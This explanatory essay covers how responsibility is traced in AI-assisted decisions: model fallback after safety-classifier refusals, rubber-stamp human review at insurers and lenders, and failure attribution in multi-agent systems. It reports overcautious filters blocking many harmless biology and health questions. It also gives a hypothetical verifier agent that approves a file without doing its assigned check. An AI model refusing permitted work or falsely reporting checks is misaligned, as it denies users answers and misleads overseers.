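Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API (the interface that connects other companies' software to the model) get a more detailed disclosure than people who use the app. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal by default when a request is flagged. If the developer has turned on fallback, the API tries another model and reports what happened.

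Suppose a developer's program sends Fable 5 a virology question and names Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The important parts of the response would look like this, in simplified form:

```
model: claude-opus-4-8

content:
  fallback    from: claude-fable-5
              to: claude-opus-4-8
              trigger: refusal, category "bio"
  text        [the answer]

stop_reason: end_turn

usage.iterations:
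  message             claude-fable-5      0 tokens written
  fallback_message    claude-opus-4-8     310 tokens written
```

**Serving model.** The top-level `model` field names the model that produced the returned message. A developer who wants to show users a single model name should use this one, not the name in the original request.

The `fallback` block marks where one model's output ends and the next one's begins. Its position matters when a classifier interrupts an answer partway through. If the program displays text as it arrives, Opus 4.8 continues from what Fable 5 had already written, so the finished answer contains text from both models. The response's opening event, sent before the switch, names Fable 5, so a program that reads only that event will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

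The trigger gives the refusal category, which is the policy area that led to the refusal. The five named categories are cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other general harms. The category can also be empty. If no model answers, the same information appears in the `stop_details` field, along with a short written explanation.

The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for each model that attempted the request, with the number of tokens it read and wrote. The list also serves as a billing record. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, where it has measured low rates of false alarms. The last model in the chain gets a `fallback_message` entry even if it also refuses, so the developer has to check `stop_reason` as well to know whether the fallback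 model answered.

These fields cover most of what a user would want to know about the switch. They don't include the classifier's version, its score or the passage that triggered it, so a developer can see that a biology filter fired but can't check whether it should have.

A refusal can also have a second cause. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API doesn't run it and returns the first model's refusal. It takes both the classifier and the overload to leave the user without an answer. The only hint of the overload is a field called `recommended_model`, which names a model to try directly. A program that displays "refused for safety reasons" would leave out the overload.

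#### Later turns without a marker

The easiest mistake to make with this format is to assume that a response without a `fallback` block came from Fable 5. After a conversation has fallen back, the API sends later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids another attempt that would probably fail. Fable 5 never receives those messages, so it doesn't refuse them and the responses contain no `fallback` block.

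If a developer displays a notice whenever that block appears, the user would see a notice for the first answer and then perhaps ten more answers from Opus 4.8 without one. The correct test on these turns is to look for a `fallback_message` entry with no `message` entry for the requested model, and to read the serving model's name at the top. Anthropic documents this test, but a developer who has read only the description of the handoff marker could easily miss it.

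The developer receives all the information in the format, but its customers see only what its program displays. A lender that used Fable 5 to draft denial letters could log every switch and never tell applicants about any of them.

### How fallback changed the benchmark scores

The switch to Opus 4.8 also made it hard to judge how good Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several testing organisations dealt with this problem. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

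On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback answers included and ranked second among all the models Vals AI had tested. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the other questions triggered the filters.

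Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5 alone. The difference of 37.62 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers published under Fable 5's name. The lower score counts unanswered questions as wrong. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62% of the questions, so it answered at most 62.38%. It got 55.56% of all the questions right, so its accuracy on those it answered was at least 89%. Its accuracy on the full test without the filter may be higher or lower than that, because the filter determined which questions it answered.

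The right score depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who plans to leave fallback on will get results close to the first score, and a customer who can't use another model's answers will get results close to the second. Neither can make much use of a score unless the tester explains how refusals were treated.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only blended results. About 8% of the tasks in its main index had fallen back to Opus 4.8. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, separated the results and found that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much switching models lowered the pass rate.

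Separating the two models' results took some work because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch between them as a separate event in its log, not in the answer. Evaluators who saved only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

### Health questions that went to another model

Anthropic's launch announcement stated that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal *JMIR AI*, found that fallback was much more common for health questions. The researchers typed 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Claude's web interface between 9 and 12 June, each in a new conversation.

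| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to Opus 4.8 before any answer | 243 | 48.6% |
| Fable 5 began to answer, then a safety filter cut it off | 21 | 4.2% |
| Fable 5 answered in full | 236 | 47.2% |

The two percentages can both be right, because Anthropic counted whole sessions across every kind of use, most of them presumably unrelated to medicine, while Adiniaev and colleagues counted single questions in one field full of biological terms. But a patient who relied on Anthropic's figure would have expected a switch to be rare, when the chance of one was about even.

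Switching correlated closely with the words in the question. Opus 4.8 received 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer" and 21 of the 22 containing "survive", but only one of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" triggered a switch, but the same question with "high" instead of "low" didn't. Adiniaev and colleagues do not conclude that particular words caused the switches, because questions with different words also ask about different things and the team didn't test controlled rewordings.

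The 500 questions were the first in alphabetical order, which over-represented some types. Adjusting for this barely changed the result, giving estimates of 47.5% and 48.8% for the full collection of 3,173. More importantly, the team didn't record what Opus 4.8 went on to write, so the study measures how often patients lost the model they had chosen but not whether they got worse advice. The 21 interrupted answers are more worrying, because a reader might see the alarming half of a medical explanation without the qualification that should have followed.

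The reviewers identified each switch from the on-screen notice. If the switches had been hidden, they would have had to infer them from the answers, with the much less certain methods outsiders use to test for secretly substituted models.

The June figures are out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many it considered very likely harmless, because it would otherwise have had to delay the model by weeks or months.

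### Present practice

Anthropic's current apps show a notice when they switch from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, and label the response with the name of the model that answered. The model menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, which avoids the unmarked later turns that can occur through the API. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and the user chooses whether to edit the request or send it to another model. Claude refuses attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and no other model answers them.

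OpenAI now tells users more about its safety checks than about the model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, describes a notice that a response may take longer. The answer then either continues or doesn't appear. The document describes no automatic switch to another model. An earlier version quoted a notice that let the user retry with a faster and possibly less capable model. Under that earlier design, the user chooses the substitute, so there is little to disclose afterwards.

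OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most capable cybersecurity models and return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If a company hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the whole company can lose access because of one person's requests. The error code identifies the policy, but an employee who receives it may not have made the requests that triggered it.

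Some users still report unexplained switches, though these reports are unconfirmed. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, people describe selecting GPT-5.6 and finding GPT-5.5-mini in the server's data. One of them also saw a warning that someone else might be using the account, so a security rule may have caused the switch rather than a content filter.

When Adiniaev and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 500 questions, it refused 95 outright instead of switching models as Fable 5 does. Fable 5 had passed only 25 of those 95 to Opus 4.8. A refusal makes clear which model failed to answer, but it gives the user less than a substitute model's answer would.

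Switches for reasons other than safety get less attention. When a requested model is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns an error instead of using a fallback. GitHub, whose Copilot coding assistant offers models from several companies, did use a fallback in July, when GPT-5.3-Codex became unreliable. GitHub (2026) announced on its public status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic, and advised users to select another model. A programmer who read the page would have known that some of that afternoon's code might have come from a different model, but would have needed the record of each response to find out which code did.

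## Human review: whether the person decided or only approved

A log can prove that a router replaced one model with another, because the software that made the switch also wrote the entry. An entry for a human reviewer may show only that someone clicked "confirm" on a loan denial at noon. A reviewer who studied the whole file and one who confirmed forty proposals in a minute leave the same kind of entry.

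Replay can't establish whether the person decided either, because a reviewer can pass the but-for test without reading the file. An investigator has to find out whether a different file could have led the reviewer to a different answer.

Punzi and colleagues write human oversight as a function with three inputs: the case data, the machine's prediction, and any expertise or material that only the person has. If the screen shows no case data and the reviewer knows nothing else about the applicant, their answer can depend only on the prediction. The reviewer in the loan record was in that position because they worked only from the proposal.

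A person can own a judgment that a machine produced. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives the example of a scientist who reviews a paper and submits a criticism written by a language model. The scientist may have checked the criticism and be able to defend it, or may not understand it. A trace can show where the criticism came from, but not whether the scientist adopted it. Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer a challenge and correct mistakes. A lender could try this by asking its reviewers to justify some of last week's denials from the files.

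### Evidence beyond the signature

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Two seconds is too short to read a file | A reviewer may leave a file open during lunch |
| Overturn rate | No overturns in thousands of cases suggests that nobody is checking | A very accurate machine also leaves little to overturn |
| Information on screen | A reviewer can't catch an error in a file they never see | The reviewer may not read what the screen shows |
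| Authority to disagree | Quotas or penalties can make overturning costly | A manual may grant a power that managers discourage |
| Order of steps | A view recorded before the recommendation appears is independent of it | The reviewer may then switch to the machine's answer without thinking |

The overturn rate is the easiest of these to compute, but it is often ambiguous. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer overturns exactly those 50, for an overturn rate of 5%. A careless reviewer who overturns 50 at random has the same rate but would catch only two or three of the errors on average. An auditor who has only the overturn rate can't tell the two reviewers apart.

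Comparing reviewers' decisions with and without the recommendation is more informative. If reviewers deny 90% of cases when they see a recommendation to deny, and 60% of comparable cases when they see no recommendation, the recommendation raises the denial rate by a net 30 percentage points.

The figure is net because some reviewers may react against the machine. Out of 100 cases, the recommendation might turn 30 approvals into denials and change nothing else, or it might turn 40 approvals into denials and 10 denials into approvals. The chance that the recommendation changed the outcome for any one of the 90 denied applicants is therefore between 33% and 44%. The lender can't truthfully tell that applicant that the machine decided, or that the reviewer would have reached the same result alone.

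The lender must choose at random which cases to show without a recommendation, so that the two groups are comparable. The groups must also be large enough. With 200 cases in each, the margin of error on the 30 points would be about eight points either way.

Even a precise figure doesn't show that the recommendation did harm, because the machine may have been right when it changed the reviewer's mind. To check that, the lender can plant recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it stops those decisions before they reach an applicant.

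### Experiments on what reviewers see

Several experiments have tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

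| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

All of these radiologists could see the scan and were free to disagree with the suggestion. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different scans, and no group worked without suggestions, so harder images may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 80% to 20%. A hospital could have truthfully written "a radiologist examined this scan" on every case, including those in which the suggestion probably determined the answer.

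Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. One group got sound advice on every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the bad advice lowered the scores, although the study was small and used written cases.

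Reviewers are more independent when they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others first had to record a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. A lender that adopted this order would have better grounds for saying that its reviewers make the decisions, but it couldn't assume that those decisions would improve.

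Reviewers can also catch a machine's mistakes in ordinary work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software shows staff a risk score for each call. A technical fault had made it show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. The radiologists could compare the suggestion with the scan and still made mistakes, so access to the evidence is necessary for a real check but doesn't guarantee one.

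### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known dispute over how long reviewers spend on each case concerns the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether Cigna's policy covers the claimed test or treatment for the listed diagnosis. If it doesn't, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor to sign off the denial.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one said. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, including one for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient received a letter, signed by the doctor,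 saying that the test was not "medically necessary".

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. The company says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed. The patients suing Cigna call this review "superficial rubber-stamping".

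An average review time can also make batch work look less careful than it is. A doctor who spends a minute checking that the same policy excludes 50 identical claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim. If the policy depends only on the codes, that minute might be enough.

But Cigna's own list of what the doctors reviewed doesn't mention medical records, which casts doubt on the claim that a doctor decided. If the doctors saw only the codes and the policy, they could confirm that the software applied the rule correctly, but not whether a patient needed the test for a reason the code left out. The most accurate disclosure would then be that the claim was refused under a coverage rule and a doctor checked that the codes matched the policy. A letter signed by a doctor and citing medical necessity suggests instead that the doctor made a judgment about the patient.

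A later investigation of a different part of Cigna's work bears on reviewers' authority to disagree. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on cases. Debby Day, who had worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching errors in the files that nurses prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and prevented an almost certain denial. The mistake closely resembles the false bankruptcy, and Day would probably have missed it in a faster review.

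In March 2025 the judge in the PxDx case let part of it continue. The court dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because, by Cigna's account of the ruling, they could point to nothing in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. Courthouse News reported that claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The dispute is therefore about whether Cigna did what it told its members it would do.

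No court has yet ruled on how the doctors worked. Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. By late August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). That document proposed giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can proceed on behalf of everyone affected. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

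### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the UnitedHealth case, a program may influence the decision before the doctor sees anything. The insurer's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to end coverage, which the company denies.

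UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the program, including to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies.

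Even if all of this is accurate, nH Predict could still cause a patient to lose coverage earlier. Suppose it predicts a stay of 17 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16, and a doctor then ends the coverage. If the program had predicted 25 days, the review might have come a week later, giving the patient another week of care. The program would have influenced the timing of the review, even though the doctor decided the case on its merits. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgment, so the size of this effect depends on how often they depart from the prediction.

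Reviewers' incentives could limit how often they override the tool's prediction. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes internal documents, first reported by STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Applied to a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave almost no room for judgment. The company has described the tool as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

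Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also explains the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which circulated widely in September. The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, so the 90% figure doesn't cover the other 99,800 denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest is probably lower, though it could still be high. A reversal also doesn't show that a machine made the original decision. A doctor may have reviewed the original file carefully, then changed the decision when new documents arrived.

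The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. A before-and-after comparison like this could reveal a machine's influence, but naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month that nH Predict came into use, so new staff and policies could account for some or all of the increase.

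The order also shows where to look for evidence of human involvement. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. To test that promise, the court ordered the company to produce policies and training materials going back to January 2017, documents on whether its developers had designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. The court also ordered the records of the company's internal AI review board, but not the program's source code, data or rules. The code could show how nH Predict arrived at a figure of 17 days, but not what happened to a coordinator who disagreed with it.

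UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified a class by then. Three days earlier, it had given the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

European courts have addressed this question under data protection law, which gives people extra rights when a decision about them is fully automated. Under the EU court's ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a bank employee signs every refusal that follows a poor score.

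The court was concerned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted. They would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank wouldn't know. The agency would know but would have no duty to explain an automated decision. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU, but a national court must still find out how strongly a particular lender draws on the score. Comparing reviewers who see a recommendation with reviewers who don't would provide direct evidence of how strongly the lender relies on it.

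In the Amsterdam cases, Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had investigated before anyone lost an account, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had been meaningfully involved. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed about several of the drivers. It knew that employees had taken part, but found that Uber had not supplied enough evidence to show that their contribution was much more than symbolic.

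Ola, another ride-hailing company, had a weaker position on deductions from drivers' earnings, because the District Court had already found in 2021 that Ola's system made them without any human involvement. The Court of Appeal also treated Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles as part of automated decision-making about the drivers. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information that the appeal ruling required.

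### Human work sold as automation

Companies also make the opposite misstatement, mostly to investors and customers. Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million while telling investors that the app worked without human intervention except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal figures on automation.

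A shopper would have had no reason to suspect that contractors were involved, because the app sent the confirmation either way. The but-for test is clear here because the purchases would have stopped without the contractors. The trace would show their role only if the software recorded which steps people carried out. An outsider could learn more by comparing the number of orders with the size of the workforce.

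Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that the company had misled investors about the system. At first, Presto did not disclose that the speech technology in all its installed units belonged to another company. It later claimed that its own version eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

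Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of Presto's orders. By then the company had stopped claiming that its system needed no human intervention and claimed instead that it needed none from restaurant staff. The new claim could be literally true, since the people helping worked elsewhere, but a restaurant owner could easily mistake it for the old one.

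### When reviewing only the exceptions is enough

This doesn't mean a person should review every case, because reviewing everything can easily become the kind of mass approval that the Cigna patients allege. Suppose a lender has five reviewers, who together have 40 hours a day. If they review all 1,000 applications, each application gets 2.4 minutes. If the software sends them only the 100 doubtful ones, each gets 24 minutes, which is long enough to open the credit file and call the bureau.

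The best evidence for directing human attention this way comes from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025) randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, and only the highest-scoring scans went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The scored group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in it, compared with 5.0 in the usual group. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports giving low-risk cases less human attention but doesn't show that they need none.

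Review by exception works only if the software sends people the cases it gets wrong. Many systems send the cases where the prediction is most uncertain, which misses errors in predictions rated as highly certain. The bankruptcy rule gives a definite result whenever it finds an entry on the file, so a filter based on uncertainty would never have sent the mistaken match to a reviewer. The lender in the example avoids this by reviewing every proposed denial, though that wouldn't catch a mistaken approval.

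The lender also has to check the cases that nobody reviews. It can send a random sample to people who don't know what the software decided. If they examine 300 cases and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. The lender has to repeat the check because the mix of applicants changes over time, which may make the model less reliable.

The people who handle exceptions need the case file, time to read it, and the freedom to overturn the result without missing a target. Otherwise, the exceptions get no more real review than the other cases.

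The lender must also describe its arrangement case by case, because a general claim of human oversight misleads applicants whose files nobody read. If no one looked at an approval, the lender can accurately say that the software decided and that staff check a sample of such decisions. For a denial, the lender can say that a reviewer confirmed it and describe what the reviewer had on the screen, including whether the software's recommendation was already showing.

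## Finding the agent and step behind a failure in a team of AI agents

In a team of AI agents, the reviewer may also be a language model. Each agent has its own instructions and tools, and learns about the others' work from their messages or from shared files. In Magentic-One, which appears in several of the studies below, an orchestrator gives tasks to agents that browse the web or read files, then decides what to do with their answers.

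A false fact may do no visible harm until a later step depends on it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates the point where an error originates from the points where it takes effect, first becomes visible, causes further symptoms and makes the task fail. Some failed Magentic-One runs last 130 steps, so an error can originate long before the task fails.

### Two definitions of the culprit

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automated failure attribution, in which software finds the agent and step responsible for a failure. They look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have reversed the failure. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then:

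```
D(i, t) = 1   if Z(run) = 1
              and Z(run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected) = 0

decisive error = the pair (i, t) with D(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t
```

This is a but-for test on single steps, with a rule for choosing among several that pass.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it.

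Suppose a lender uses five agents to assess the applicant whose credit file lists someone else's bankruptcy.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for a bankruptcy check |
| 2 | Search agent | Finds a bankruptcy under the same name and reports it as the applicant's, although the birth date differs |
| 3 | Policy agent | Correctly reports that the lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy |
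| 4 | Verifier | Has the job of comparing birth dates, but approves the file without doing so |
| 5 | Writer | Recommends denial |

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have led to a loan. Under the first definition, the search agent made the decisive error because step 2 came first. Under the second, the verifier is at fault because the team could still have recovered until step 4. If the verifier's instructions had covered only arithmetic, the search agent would be at fault under both definitions. Applying the second definition therefore requires a record of each agent's duties as well as its actions.

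*SearchAuditor* (2026) explicitly rejects labelling the verifier's step as the decisive one. Its rules choose the step that set the run on the wrong path, because almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued later. This suits an engineer who wants to improve the search agent, but one who wants to know why the safeguard failed needs the second definition. A lender can avoid the dispute by disclosing that the search agent introduced the error and the verifier missed it.

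Under the first definition, as under any but-for test, neither error counts as the cause when two independent errors would each have caused the failure. In such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a measure of partial failure, which may not exist for a yes-or-no loan decision. Contingencies work better for cases with two such errors.

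### Who&When in 2025

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test automated attribution. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software had assembled most of the teams, while 58 of the logs came from Magentic-One. Three experts identified the decisive error in each log, which took them about 84 hours in total.

A language model, usually GPT-4o, then tried to find the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. These are the averages across both types of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer:

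| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it was less accurate than guessing for finding the step. A different method was best for finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy.

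A model can also name the right agent fairly often by chance, because each log involves only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 6.90%. In many cases, it blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. An operator that disclosed only the agent's name would appear to understand failures it had not explained.

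The methods were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. An operator could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to tell a customer what went wrong in a particular case.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models are much better at judging whole logs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the 126 Who&When logs from automatically built teams. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 45.2% of the logs, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. GPT-4o scored about 13% with this method in 2025.

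Other researchers have improved the method instead of the model. DCFA builds a dependency graph, which shows which steps relied on which earlier ones. A language model first lists possible mistakes, then draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. DCFA then picks a likely cause of the failure and searches the graph in both directions for a likelier one. Wang and colleagues report that DCFA improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods.

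*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also tracks what happens to a mistake as it moves through the graph. The method starts from the final failure and traces the information behind it backwards. A language model then works forwards, marking where each error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. Without that search, step accuracy on the automatically built teams fell from 50.00% to 33.33%.

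| Method | Right step, automatically built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Whole log, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45.2–50.0% | Not tested |
| CHIEF, a dependency-graph method | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Error propagation, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Liao and colleagues used the same model as the 2025 study, so their better procedure probably accounts for most of the gain. But they also gave the model fixed rules for assigning responsibility, such as when to blame the planner and when to blame the agent that carried out the plan, so part of the improvement may come from matching the annotators' conventions.

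Scores are slightly higher on a wider set of tests. *BLADE* (2026) reports average step accuracy across five sets of natural and planted failures of 52.0% for whole-log judging and 57.6% for its own method, which audits how agents use information.

A method can also score well by using a shortcut, such as always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite research in which this shortcut was right 67–96% of the time on existing test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as the gain over a rule based only on a step's position.

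Incomplete logs limit every method. The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not the full instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the failures can't be attributed reliably without this information. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete records of 220 failures. With these records, an AI investigator identified the right step in 30.3% of cases and the right agent in about 66%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 17% and about 54%.

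### Replaying the run with a corrected step

All the methods in the table above involve judging a correction without trying it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that researchers define the cause of a failure by what would have happened if something had been changed, but mostly infer it from transcripts. They want investigators to replay the run from a saved state, changing only the suspected mistake.

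Chen and colleagues gave their AI investigator this ability, which raised its step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Its accuracy at naming the agent barely changed. The gain may be small partly because of what they measured. A successful correction shows that changing a step could have rescued the run, but not that a human expert would blame that step.

A rerun with a correction also needs an uncorrected rerun as a control, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. In one set of mathematics tasks, *MASIF* (2026) found that 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when restarted with no correction.

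Canale and Soulis built such a control into ReplayRCA, which tests single agents doing a retailer's office work. A model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action. On 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, compared with 42.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 36.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable ran below its highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

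In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five without a correction. Fable instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none without the lookup. Because both corrections helped, the replay alone didn't identify a single step that caused the failure. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and no reruns succeeded, compared with three when the agent repeated its original refund.

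GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth at repairing the failures, but it would have ranked first if the score had measured agreement with the other models about which step to blame. A model can therefore be good at picking the step that others would pick without being the best at fixing the problem.

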